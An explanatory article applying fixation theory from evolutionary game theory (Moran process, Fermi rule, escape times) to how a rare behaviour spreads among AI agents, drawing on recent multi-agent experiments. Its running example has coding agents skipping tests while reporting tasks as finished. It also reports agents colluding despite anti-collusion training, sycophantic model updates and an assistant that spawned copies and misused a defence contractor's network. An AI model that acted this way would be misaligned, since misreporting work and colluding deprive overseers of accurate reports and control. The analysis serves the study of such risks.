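# Fixation and escape times: estimating whether a rare behaviour takes over a population of AI agents

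## Mutants, drift and selection in a finite population

Fixation occurs when every member of a population has the same behaviour. The term comes from population genetics, where it refers to a gene variant spreading to the whole population, and evolutionary game theory uses it for behaviours that spread by copying. For example, in a group of a hundred AI agents that occasionally copy one another's behaviour, ninety-nine might handle a task one way and one might handle it differently. The question is whether all hundred will end up behaving like the one, and if so, when.

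The population has N agents, of which n have the rare behaviour. Here N = 100 and n = 1. The agents with the rare behaviour are called mutants, or type A, and the other N − n are called residents, or type B. These terms come from biology, and a mutant behaviour can be better than the resident one, worse, or just different. The simplest version of the theory assumes a well-mixed population, in which every agent is equally likely to meet or observe every other.

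### One copy at a time

The number n changes only when one agent's behaviour replaces another's. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes several rules for how this can happen. A standard one is the Moran process. Each update copies one member, chosen with probability proportional to its success, and the copy replaces a member chosen at random. N therefore stays constant, and n rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. The probabilities of a rise and a fall are the transition rates, T⁺ and T⁻. A generation is N updates.

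Pairwise comparison is another family of rules, in which members change behaviour without being removed. One member compares its payoff with another's and adopts the other's behaviour with a probability that grows with the other's payoff advantage. It sometimes adopts the worse behaviour. Traulsen and Hauert describe a genetic interpretation of such processes, in which successful types leave more offspring, and a cultural one, in which individuals imitate success. AI agents could fit either. An agent that reads a colleague's transcript and changes its method is imitating. An operator who shuts down a weak agent and starts a second copy of a strong one is running something close to a Moran process.

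Copying cannot bring back a behaviour that no agent shows any more. Once n reaches 0 or N, it stays there, so these two states are called absorbing. If copying is the only source of change, every finite population eventually reaches one of them, because any mixture has some chance, however small, of doing so.

Suppose first that the two behaviours succeed equally well. Then T⁺ equals T⁻ at every n, and n changes by chance alone, which biologists call drift. (Physicists use "drift" for the systematic part of the motion, which biologists call selection.) When there is one mutant among the hundred members, the next change in n is as likely to remove it as to add a second, so half of all such mutants disappear at the first change. One member's behaviour must eventually take over the population, and with equal success all hundred members have the same chance of being its source. The mutant's chance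 is therefore 1/100, or 1/N in general, and n mutants together have a chance of n/N.

That chance is the fixation probability. The other quantity of interest is the time to fixation, for which Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, distinguish two averages. The mean fixation time is the average time until either behaviour has taken over. The conditional mean fixation time is the average over only the runs in which the mutants take over. For a hundred agents under pure drift, Traulsen and Hauert's formulas give a mean fixation time of about 5 generations from a single mutant and a conditional one of 99. The first is much shorter because the mutant is lost in 99 runs out of 100, usually early. The conditional time is therefore the one to use when estimating how long a single mutant's behaviour would take to spread to all hundred agents, if it does.

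### Selection and its intensity

Usually the two behaviours do not succeed equally, and success affects who spreads. To control how much it does so, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, introduced a single number, the selection intensity w. A member's fitness, which sets its odds of being the one that leaves a copy, is

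fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff.

At w = 0, all members have fitness 1, so only drift remains. At w = 1, fitness equals payoff. If mutants earn 2 and residents earn 1, their fitnesses are 1.1 and 1.0 at w = 0.1, and 2 and 1 at w = 1.

A lone mutant with a clear advantage can still die out by chance. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives a formula for the fixation probability of a mutant whose relative fitness is the same at every n. By this formula, a mutant with a 10 per cent advantage in a population of 100 has a fixation probability of about 9 per cent, nine times the neutral value of 1/N. A mutant with twice the residents' fitness still fails half the time. Assaf and Mobilia describe random fluctuations at w = 1 as negligible, which is fair for a population with many members of both types but not for the first few copies of a new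 behaviour.

### Payoffs and the three cases

In most situations an agent's success depends on what the others do. Evolutionary game theory describes this with four numbers, one for each kind of meeting:

| | meets an A | meets a B |
|---|---|---|
| A receives | a | b |
| B receives | c | d |

Each member's payoff is its average over meetings with all the others. With n mutants, an A meets n − 1 other A's and N − n B's, so its average is Π_A = [a(n − 1) + b(N − n)]/(N − 1). A resident's average is Π_B = [cn + d(N − n − 1)]/(N − 1). The fitness formula converts these averages into fitnesses f_A and f_B, which determine the transition rates. In the Moran process, for example, T⁺ is the chance that the process copies an A, nf_A/[nf_A + (N − n)f_B], times the chance that it removes a B, (N − n)/N.

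What matters most is the order of the four numbers, and apart from ties there are three cases.

If a > c and b > d, a mutant gets a higher payoff than a resident whether mutants are rare or common, and if both inequalities are reversed, the resident does. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

Each type may instead do better when it is rare, which happens when c > a and b > d. Selection then pushes the population towards a mixture of the two. For example, when agents choose between two servers, the server with fewer users responds faster. Games like this are called anti-coordination games. The standard example is the snowdrift game, in which snow blocks the road for two drivers and each would rather the other shovelled it.

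The third case, a > c and d > b, is a coordination game, in which each type does better when it is common. For example, an agent that writes files in a format its partners cannot read does badly until enough of them use that format. Selection pushes a mixed population towards whichever behaviour is already common enough.

In the second and third cases, both types earn the same when mutants make up a certain share of the population. For a large population, this share is x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d). In the second case, the population keeps returning to x*. One of Assaf and Mobilia's examples has a = 0.1, b = 0.7, c = 0.6 and d = 0.2, which gives x* = 1/2, so a population of 150 hovers around 75 mutants. In the third case, x* is a tipping point below which mutants tend to die out and above which they tend to take over.

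Which of the two measures matters more also depends on the case. When each type does better in the minority, the mixture can last so long that the time until it ends matters more. The chance that a small group of mutants takes over matters more when each type does better in the majority, because one type then replaces the other quickly.

### What infinite-population equations leave out

Much of evolutionary game theory assumes a population so large that chance averages out. The state is then the share of mutants, x = n/N, which follows the replicator equation, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(Π_A − Π_B). The mutants' share grows when they earn more than residents and shrinks when they earn less. A lower selection intensity w slows this change but does not alter its course.

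The equation leaves out fixation by chance. When each type does better if rare, it predicts that the mixture lasts for ever, but a finite population eventually leaves that state. Assaf and Meerson (2016), in *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations*, explain that noise makes such a stable state metastable, meaning that the population makes small excursions around it nearly all the time and, very rarely, a large one that carries it away. The escape time is the mean wait for that large excursion, which in this case ends in fixation. When each type does better if common, the equation predicts that a few mutants will always die out, although they have a small chance of taking over. When mutants always do better, it predicts that they will take over from any starting share, but the mutant with the 10 per cent advantage does so only about one time in eleven.

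Larger populations follow the equation more closely once both types are numerous. Traulsen and Hauert simulated a game in which A always does better, starting from 20 per cent mutants, and recorded how widely the outcomes had spread after one to four generations. The spread grew quickly with 100 individuals but was barely visible with 10,000. Even in the larger population, though, a single mutant's survival depends on the first few copying events. With the 10 per cent advantage, its chance of taking over is about 9 per cent in both populations.

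Population size can change which type selection favours. Taylor and colleagues give an example with payoffs a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1, where A always does better in an infinite population. In a population of 20, a lone A earns 1.02 from every meeting, while each B earns 3 from its one meeting with A and 1 from each of the others, an average of about 1.11. Selection favours B at every mixture in populations of 21 or fewer, and favours A at every mixture only in populations of 102 or more. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* proves that no finite population is large enough to always be safely treated as infinite, because at any size there are plausible situations in which selection opposes the first spread of a mutant yet favours its fixation.

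### From weak selection to finite selection

Nowak and colleagues asked how cooperation could start among defectors. Their mutant played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move, and their residents always defected. In an infinite population, a few tit-for-tat players die out. Nowak and colleagues found that in finite populations of intermediate size, a single one can take over with a probability above 1/N, the neutral benchmark. They solved the general problem for weak selection, where w is so small that selection only slightly corrects the effect of drift. For large N in the coordination case, selection favours the mutant's takeover if x* is below one third. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) recounts later work that derived the same rule for several other copying processes.

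In a population of 100 agents, a mutant counts as favoured if its chance of fixation is even slightly above 1/100, and such a mutant still almost always fails. The weak-selection limit also requires the product Nw to be small, not just w. With 100 agents, w must be well below 0.01. With a million copies, even w = 0.0001 is far outside the limit, because Nw is then 100.

*Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection* (Mobilia and Assaf, 2009) studies fixation with the WKB (Wentzel–Kramers–Brillouin) approximation, familiar to physicists from quantum mechanics. The approximation writes a probability as exp(−N times a function) and solves for that function when N is large. Earlier work had applied it to populations that die out or switch between states. Mobilia and Assaf extended it to populations that can end up either all A or all B, and their longer 2010 paper gives the details.

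In this literature, a finite population has a limited number of members, while finite selection means that w can take any value up to 1, provided it is much larger than 1/N. For the hundred agents, w must be well above 0.01. Exact sums for fixation probabilities and times already existed for processes that move one step at a time, but Assaf and Mobilia found them unwieldy, hard to use for seeing trends at large N, and impossible to extend to processes that move several steps at once. The usual shortcut, the diffusion approximation, replaces the individual jumps with a continuous random walk and is very inaccurate when selection is strong.

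The choice of regime affects the answer as well as the method. Under weak selection, a coordination mutant with a low enough tipping point is more likely to fix than a neutral mutant. Assaf and Mobilia conclude that at finite w, selection always opposes a few such mutants replacing the residents of a large population.

### Abstract players and AI agents

Mobilia and Assaf checked their formulas against numerical solutions of the same model and found excellent agreement. This is good evidence that the approximation solves the model, but it doesn't show that any real population follows the model. The model's players are abstract, each with a type, a payoff and a chance to leave a copy, so whether the theory applies to AI agents still has to be checked.

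Drift and selection seem to have counterparts in groups of language models. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, had copies of GPT-4o agree on a name for an object, either "Dog" or "Cat", through random pairwise exchanges. Among 8 agents, the winner varied from run to run. Among 800, a slight bias made "Cat" win consistently. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated similar games with choice probabilities taken from four models. They found that the population size at which chance stops mattering ranged from 2 to around 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the pair of words. Both studies began with undecided agents, so neither covers the harder case of one mutant among 99 settled residents.

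Other researchers have applied the copying models directly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports Moran simulations with 12 agents using strategies written by language models. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, measured what five commercial models earned in a game where six players must jointly fill a pool to avert a disaster, and fed those payoffs into a pairwise-comparison rule. In a population of 6, the rule favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute less than its partners. In a population of 30, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk of disaster was moderate or high. The same models won under stronger selection but not under weak selection, so the result depended on w. The payoffs came from real play, but the researchers assumed both w and the copying rule, since no agent in the experiment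 copied another.

Payoffs are an uncertain guide to what language models do. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard theory this does not change the game, but cooperation rates changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. If the size of the numbers in a prompt can change how an agent plays, those numbers cannot simply be used as a, b, c and d in the table. It is safer to measure how often AI agents switch behaviour and to take T⁺ and T⁻ from that.

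## Deciding what counts as an individual, a copy and a takeover among AI agents

Measuring T⁺ and T⁻ for AI agents requires first deciding what counts as one agent. This is harder for software than for animals, because programs can share a memory, run as many copies at once, or all change together when a developer updates them.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who lets an assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in this group has been using a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or as eighteen. Arbel and colleagues want the law to reward and punish AI agents directly, so they group together whatever shares the same goals. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes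 six possible boundaries of an AI self, including a model's weights (the numbers set by training), a single running instance, and the whole system around the model.

For a fixation estimate, an individual is the smallest unit that can change its behaviour without the others changing too. Eighteen copies count as one individual if the behaviour comes from a single instruction file that they all read each time they act, but as eighteen if it comes from notes that each copy keeps for itself. The same group of copies can therefore have a different population size for each behaviour.

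The weights are often the wrong thing to count when deciding how many individuals a population of agents contains. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran fifty agents on a single model, each with a fixed persona and a memory that it wrote itself. They then swapped either personas or memories between ordinary agents and one with a strongly authoritarian persona. Either swap moved the recipient's personality-test results about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor's. When they restarted a simulated world after two agents had exchanged memories and conversation histories, each behaved like the other from its next turn. The single model therefore ran fifty individuals, and copying a memory copied much of the behaviour. The 60 per cent figure comes from one authoritarian donor and one model, so it may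 not hold for others.

### Four ways to gain a carrier

Suppose ninety-nine of a hundred coding agents run the tests before reporting a task as finished, and one skips them. Skipping can spread through what the agents read, users' choice of assistant, training, or a new release. Each route has its own population size, N, and its own unit of time.

| Route | What N counts | n rises when | n falls when | Unit of time | Does the behaviour persist in its new carrier? |
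|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation in shared context | Agents that decide separately | An agent reads of the behaviour and adopts it | An agent drops it or starts with a fresh context | A round of reading and acting | Only while the context or a saved memory lasts |
| Switching by users or operators | Users or operators who choose separately | One moves to an assistant that shows it | One moves away from such an assistant | A round of comparing and choosing | Yes, until the next switch |
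| Training on model outputs | Models | A model learns it from a carrier's outputs | A developer retires or retrains a carrier | A training run | Yes, in the weights, if it transfers at all |
| Release of a new version | Deployments that update separately | A deployment moves to a version with it | A deployment moves to a version without it | A release | Yes, until the next update |

A behaviour can spread by imitation through shared context without adding agents or changing any model. For example, an agent might read a log in which another agent skipped the tests and was praised for speed, and then skip them too. If every agent reconsiders its behaviour once per round, a round is one generation. However, shared text can reach every agent at once. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a system in which agents propose norms in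 plain language, vote on them, and receive the winning norm as a broadcast that shapes their next decisions. Such a broadcast can take n from a handful to N in one step, which a process that changes n by at most one per step cannot represent.

When a behaviour spreads because users switch assistants, N is the number of people choosing. An operator who runs fifty agents under one setting counts as one individual, because all fifty change when the setting does. This route comes closest to the pairwise-comparison rules of evolutionary game theory, since people hear how well other people's tools work and sometimes switch.

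Training acts on whole models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a trained model as the organism, and fine-tuning, next-generation training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as reproduction. Learning within a single training run counts as development, like an animal growing up. The population size N is then the number of models, which can be small even when each model serves millions of people.

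Whether a trained model inherits the behaviour is uncertain. The clearest experiments concern subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses a version in which a teacher model is instructed to love cats and then writes number sequences. The researchers filter out any reference to cats, fine-tune a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the teacher's answers, and ask it fifty questions about its favourite animal.

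*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the student only sometimes acquires the trait, and ties the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. The copy can also be inexact. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to show a trait related to the teacher's. For this route, T⁺ is therefore the rate of training runs on a carrier's outputs multiplied by the chance that such a run passes the trait on. That chance needs to be measured for each trait and each pair of models.

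A release can change every agent that uses the model. Arbel and colleagues mention the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users and validate their doubts. If all hundred coding agents call the same model and receive its updates together, N is 1 for this route, and the outcome depends on the developer's decision rather than on drift or selection. If operators update at different times, N is the number of operators. If the developer keeps a version fixed between releases, as Anthropic promises to do for the lifetime of Claude Sonnet 4.6, n does not change during that time.

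A behaviour can spread by several routes in turn. Agents may pick up test-skipping from a shared log, and a developer may later train a new model on their transcripts. The two steps need separate estimates because a round of reading may take minutes, while a training run may take weeks.

### Why inheritance comes first

In the Moran process, a copy keeps its type until another copy replaces it. But an agent that picked up a behaviour from its context may lose it without interacting with another agent. Suppose each of the hundred agents starts with a fresh context once every ten generations on average, and a fresh agent runs the tests. Even if all hundred are skipping the tests, about ten will go back to running them within a generation. The state n = N is then no longer absorbing, so skipping cannot fixate.

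Test-skipping can still last a long time. If agents pick up the habit faster than fresh contexts remove it, n fluctuates around a high share of the population in a metastable state, as the number of infected people does when those who recover can catch the disease again. Provided fresh agents never start skipping tests spontaneously, n = 0 remains absorbing, and the escape time is the mean wait until skipping dies out. Someone who overlooks the clearing of contexts would therefore predict the wrong final outcome.

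Chance may not spread the clearing evenly either, because an operator who wipes a shared log resets every agent that depended on it at once.

Most experiments on social influence among language models do not test inheritance. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) gave models personality questionnaires before and after more than 3,500 three-player games of cooperation and betrayal. Llama 3.3-70B's agreeableness score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.32 after games with one benevolent and one malicious partner, while gpt-oss-120b's hardly changed. Because each game began with fresh agents, the experiment measured a shift within one conversation and did not estimate the chance that an agent carries the shift into the next.

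In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) made inheritance explicit. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a task). In one market, agents paid for every token of text they produced and went bankrupt when their balance fell below zero. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one. The model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral condition, the researchers randomly chose both the two agents to remove each round and the parents of their replacements.

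After 25 rounds, all 20 agents descended from a single founder in 8 of 10 runs of the token market and in none of the 10 neutral runs. Turnover was almost the same in both, at about two agents per round, or about 50 replacements (2.5 generations) in total. Under pure drift in a Moran process, a single founder's descendants would take 19 generations on average to fill a population of 20. The neutral result is therefore expected, and selection explains why single founders' descendants took over so quickly in the token market.

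In those eight runs, a line of descent took over. The model had rewritten the prompt at every copying, so the twenty survivors could all carry different texts. Their behaviour had changed too. Nobody fined wrong answers, but accuracy in the token market fell from 37 to 10 per cent because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. To speak of fixation here, a researcher has to choose one test that sorts every agent into type A or type B, such as whether it shows any working, and apply it throughout.

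### Why mutation turns fixation into a balance

A mutation, in this setting, is any change of behaviour that does not come from copying another member. An agent might skip the tests because a task is urgent, or merely because language models choose their words partly at random. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) shows what this does to the transition rates. In its model, a person who works without AI starts using it in a given round with average probability

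r = μ + (1 − μ) x [1/2 + (β/4)D].

Here x is the share of people already using AI, D is the average payoff advantage of using it, β is the strength of selection, and μ is the chance of exploring, which means switching without copying anyone. When nobody uses AI, x is 0 and the copying term vanishes, but r is still μ. A similar term applies to people who give up AI, so neither x = 0 nor x = 1 is absorbing any more. If the two options have equal payoffs, exploration pushes x towards one half. Modellers sometimes add mutation to prevent absorption, as in *Trust or Check?* (2026), where random switching lets populations of users and AI creators leave states in which everyone does the same thing.

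*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who imitate each other's choice of assistant. Each user has two "genes", a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude (collective or selfish) that the user asks the model to take. The models wrote strategies in advance, 512 for each of the six combinations in each of three games, and turned them into code. In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares them equally. In the collective-risk game, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster. In the third game, the players harvest a resource that regrows.

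In every generation, users play in groups of 4 or 64, and then each compares payoffs with one random peer. The user copies that peer's model and attitude with a probability given by the Fermi rule,

p = 1/(1 + exp[−β(peer's payoff − own payoff)]),

with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and an imitation strength β of 1. Equal payoffs give an even chance of copying. The largest possible gap in the peer's favour raises it only to 73 per cent, and the largest gap the other way still leaves 27 per cent. After copying, each gene mutates with probability 0.25 per cent.

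The 512 users have 1,024 genes between them, so about 2.6 genes change per generation. If all 512 users ever agreed, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that they still agreed after the next round of mutation. The population therefore never fixates. In 100 runs of 2,000 generations for each game and group size, it settled into fluctuating around a typical mixture.

In groups of 64, selfish settings made up between 81 and 91 per cent of the population over the last hundred generations, depending on the game. Cooperation did better in groups of 4, where the collective share reached 40 per cent in the public goods game and 56 per cent in the harvesting game. The most common single combination at β = 1 was a selfish GPT-5.4 Mini in the collective-risk game with groups of 64, at 80 per cent. Raising β to 4 increased its share to 93 per cent.

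The standard errors suggest that these averages reflect runs that ended with a mix of agents, rather than runs that each ended nearly uniform but with different winners. In groups of 4, the selfish GPT-5.4 Mini averaged a 38 per cent share in the collective-risk game, with a standard error of 2 points. If its share had been either 0 or 100 per cent in each of the 100 runs, the standard error would have been about 5 points.

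"Takeover" needs another definition in such a population. It could mean that the share of carriers passes a level fixed in advance, such as 90 per cent, and stays above it for a set number of generations. By that standard, the 93 per cent average would suggest a takeover, but the 80 per cent average would not. Researchers would then estimate the mean time until the share reaches that level.

In an earlier study by the same research group, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 each for an aggressive, a cooperative and a neutral attitude. Twelve agents then went through a Moran process. An agent's type was its attitude, and for every match it drew a strategy at random from the 25 for that attitude. There was no mutation, so a lost attitude could not return, and each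 run stopped once all twelve agents had the same attitude.

With four aggressive agents out of twelve, the neutral chance of an aggressive win is 33 per cent. With the plainest prompt, aggression won 14 of 100 runs with ChatGPT-4o's strategies and 4 with Claude's. With eight aggressive agents, the neutral chance is 67 per cent, and aggression won 66 runs with ChatGPT-4o's strategies and 36 with Claude's. Claude's aggressive strategies did worse than chance from both starting points, while ChatGPT-4o's roughly matched it when they started in the majority. Random errors in play helped aggression in most settings. When Claude had criticised and rewritten its own strategies, for instance, errors raised its aggressive wins from 16 to 37 in runs that began with equal numbers.

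Every run of the twelve-agent study ended in fixation, and no run of the 512-user study did. The researchers' choice of mutation rate determined this difference, so it is not evidence about language models. The results that depend on the models are which type wins in the first study and which mixture prevails in the second.

The mutation rate of a real population has to be measured. A neutral takeover of a hundred agents takes 99 generations on average. For it to finish before the next mutant appears, each agent would have to switch spontaneously less than once in about 10,000 generations, which is hard to achieve in a system that samples its output at random. Where each type does better in the minority, the time between mutants has to be compared with the escape time instead, and the limit on the mutation rate is usually even stricter.

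Mutation can also favour some behaviours over others. In the neutral condition of Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent without any selection. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the rewriting model may have tended to produce more careful prompts. Learning is a stronger form of this bias. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves that selection among fixed behaviours can take arbitrarily long when the favoured one starts out rare, but that the time no longer depends on initial rarity if individuals learn and pass on what they learned. If agents each discover independently that skipping tests saves time, n will rise as if they were copying one another. Running some agents in isolation would show how much of the rise happens without copying.

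### Imitation through a shared record

In the experiments in *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), agents respond to one another. Eight agents decide at the same time whether to collude, for example by paying into a common pool. If the number who collude reaches a threshold, everyone's capital grows by 20 per cent. If too few do, the colluders lose 20 per cent and the others lose nothing. They play three rounds, and after each one all eight see everyone's choice and the result. The agents run on Qwen3-8B, either as released or after training against collusion with DPO or GRPO.

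With a threshold of four, training reduced collusion from 76.8 per cent to 57.1 per cent with DPO and 35.7 per cent with GRPO, but the reduction did not last. At thresholds of two and four, early successes encouraged more agents to join, and collusion rose from round to round. At six and eight, early failures reduced it, often almost to zero. The size of the reward mattered less than the threshold. Han, Xiong and colleagues describe one run of the GRPO-trained model in which five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

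Although all eight agents ended up colluding, the run differs from fixation in several ways. It began with a majority of colluders, well above that model's average of about three in eight, so a rare mutant did not take over. The number of colluders rose by two in one step. No agent's weights changed during play, and the habit persisted in the history that every agent received with its prompt. An agent that joined without that history would start from its trained preference.

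The same group's bargaining experiment has this property too. Eight agents with opposed roles negotiated a number, such as a noise limit, over six rounds, and the researchers counted how often agents proposed a change against their own side's interest. With most of the models, these lapses became more common over the rounds. The agents kept no messages from one round to the next, only a short file summarising past experience, so whatever they had learned was in that file.

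The collusion game also doesn't fit the assumption that agents copy success. When collusion worked, all eight agents gained equally, including those who had stayed out, and when it failed, only the colluders lost. A colluder never did better than a non-colluder in the same round, so a Fermi rule comparing their payoffs would never favour collusion, yet the agents took it up. In the traced run, two initially cautious agents referred in their written reasoning to the previous round's five colluders and guessed that others would draw the same conclusion.

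## Telling which way selection points and computing the takeover exactly

If n changes by one at a time, fixation probabilities and times depend only on the transition rates T⁺ and T⁻, whatever produces those rates. The theory therefore still applies when agents don't copy whoever earns most, as in the collusion game. Anyone who has measured both rates at every n from 1 to N − 1 can calculate these probabilities and times without using payoffs.

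### The sign of T⁺ − T⁻

Mutants tend to increase at a given n if T⁺ is larger than T⁻, and to decrease if it is smaller. We can therefore identify the three cases from the sign of T⁺ − T⁻ across all n, without knowing the payoffs. One behaviour dominates if the sign never changes, the two coexist if it turns from positive to negative as n grows, and selection favours the majority if it turns from negative to positive.

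In a game with payoffs a, b, c and d, T⁺ is larger than T⁻ exactly when mutants earn more than residents on average, under both the Moran process and the Fermi rule. The payoff difference is linear in n, so it changes sign at most once, close to the share x*. Rates measured from language models need not follow a linear pattern, and T⁺ − T⁻ could then change sign several times.

The formula for x* ignores the fact that an agent does not meet itself. In a population of N, the sign actually changes at

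n* = [N(d − b) + a − d]/(a − b − c + d).

The correction is usually less than one agent, but it can be large when the payoffs nearly tie. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, selection favours residents in small populations and mutants in large ones. In a population of 50, n* is 13.75, so selection opposes the mutants when there are 13 or fewer of them and favours them when there are 14 or more. Checking the sign at every n is therefore safer than relying on x*.

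### The exact chance of a takeover

Let φ(n) be the chance that n mutants end up taking over, and let γ(n) = T⁻(n)/T⁺(n). Traulsen and Hauert derive φ(n) by considering a single update. The next change from n mutants leads to n + 1 or n − 1, so φ(n) is an average of φ(n + 1) and φ(n − 1), weighted by T⁺ and T⁻. Rearranging gives

φ(n + 1) − φ(n) = γ(n) × [φ(n) − φ(n − 1)].

Each extra mutant raises the chance of a takeover by γ(n) times as much as the previous one did. The first mutant raises it from 0 to φ(1). If q(k) is the product γ(1) × γ(2) × … × γ(k), the next mutant after the kth therefore adds φ(1) × q(k). All these additions must sum to 1, because N mutants have already taken over. Hence

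φ(1) = 1/[1 + q(1) + q(2) + … + q(N − 1)]

φ(n) = φ(1) × [1 + q(1) + … + q(n − 1)].

Under pure drift every γ is 1, so every q is 1 and φ(1) = 1/N. Where selection opposes mutants, γ is above 1, so the products grow, the sum is large and φ(1) is small. Where selection favours mutants, the products shrink.

### The exact time

The mean fixation time is the average number of updates that the population spends at each n, added up over all n. Starting from one mutant, the average number spent at n is

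[1 − φ(n)]/[q(n) × T⁺(n)].

For the conditional time, which covers only the runs that the mutants win, it is

φ(n) × [1 − φ(n)]/[φ(1) × q(n) × T⁺(n)].

Dividing either total by N converts it to generations. The factor 1/T⁺(n) is large where copying is slow, so the population stays longer in those states. The factor 1/q(n) is large where selection keeps bringing the population back to n, and 1 − φ(n) is small near a completed takeover because the population seldom returns from there. The conditional time has the extra factor φ(n)/φ(1) because runs that end in takeover visit the states likely to lead to it more often than other runs do. Traulsen and Hauert write both times as double sums, and Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, reduce the conditional time to a single sum equivalent to the one given here.

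Antal and Scheuring also found that, in any one game, a lone A that takes over a population of B's needs the same average time as a lone B that takes over a population of A's. They proved it by running each successful path backwards, which gives a path of equal length for the other type. Reversal changes the probability of every path by the same factor, so the spread of times is also identical. The speed of a completed takeover therefore cannot show which of the two behaviours selection favoured.

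### Three populations of a hundred

The table below applies these sums to a population of 100 under the Fermi rule, with all times in generations. All payoffs are 0 or 1 and w = 0.25, so the copying bias, w times the payoff difference, is at most 0.25. At that bias, an agent comparing itself with a more successful peer copies the peer 56 per cent of the time, and the peer would copy the agent 44 per cent of the time. Selection is weaker here than it could be among Willis and colleagues' 512 simulated users.

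| Case | a, b, c, d | Chance that one mutant takes over | Time until either type has taken over, from one mutant | Time the mutant takes when it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure drift | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 10 | 198 |
| Mutants dominate | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.22 | 16 | 58 |
| Coexistence | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.10 | 770 | 3,800 |
| Majority favoured | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.00006 | 4 | 80 |

The drift times are twice those of the Moran process, which were 5 and 99 generations, because under the Fermi rule an agent that meets an equally successful peer of the other type switches with probability one half.

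**Mutants dominate.** Here γ is e^(−0.25), or 0.78, at every n. The products q(k) are 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and so on. With the initial 1 they sum to 4.5, so a lone mutant's chance of taking over is 1/4.5, or 0.22. Traulsen and Hauert give a closed formula for this case. For n mutants in a large population, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−0.25n), which gives a 71 per cent chance for five mutants and 92 per cent for ten. The behaviour is therefore most likely to die out at the start, while few agents have it.

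In a large population, a rare mutant meets almost only residents, so its chance of establishment depends on how well it does against them. For a Moran process in which fitness equals payoff, Antal and Scheuring find that this chance approaches 1 − d/b for a lone mutant with a dominant strategy, where b is a mutant's payoff against a resident and d is a resident's payoff against another resident. A new habit that helps an agent only slightly while the others keep the old one will therefore usually die out, however good it would be once everyone had it.

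Once the mutants are established, their share grows almost exponentially until they make up about half the population. The residents' share then shrinks in the same way. Under the replicator-type equation for the Fermi rule, the growth rate is 0.124 per generation, so takeover takes about 2 ln N/0.124, or 74 generations. The exact conditional time is only 58 generations, because mutants that survive tend to have had a lucky start and because chance removes the last few residents sooner than the equation predicts. The time grows only with the logarithm of N, so doubling the population adds about 11 generations, and a successful takeover of a million agents would take about 207.

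The wait for a successful mutant can be much longer than the sweep. If each of the hundred agents spontaneously tries the better behaviour once in 10,000 generations, a mutant appears about once in 100 generations. If each mutant succeeds with probability 0.22, the average wait for a successful one is about 450 generations.

If the mutants are instead at a disadvantage of 0.25 at every n, the chance that one takes over is about 4 in a trillion. If such a takeover did happen, it would also last 58 generations on average, by Antal and Scheuring's symmetry result.

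In the coexistence case, the products fall to 0.002 at the halfway point and then climb back, and the full sum is 10, which gives a lone mutant a 0.10 chance of taking over. That figure can mislead because it doesn't show how long the outcome may take. The mutant has about a 0.20 chance of reaching an even split, after which the two types coexist for a long time and are equally likely to win. The mean time from an even split to takeover by either type is about 3,800 generations. The leading WKB estimate, from the theory of metastable states, is about 2,900 generations, which is 22 per cent too low at this population size.

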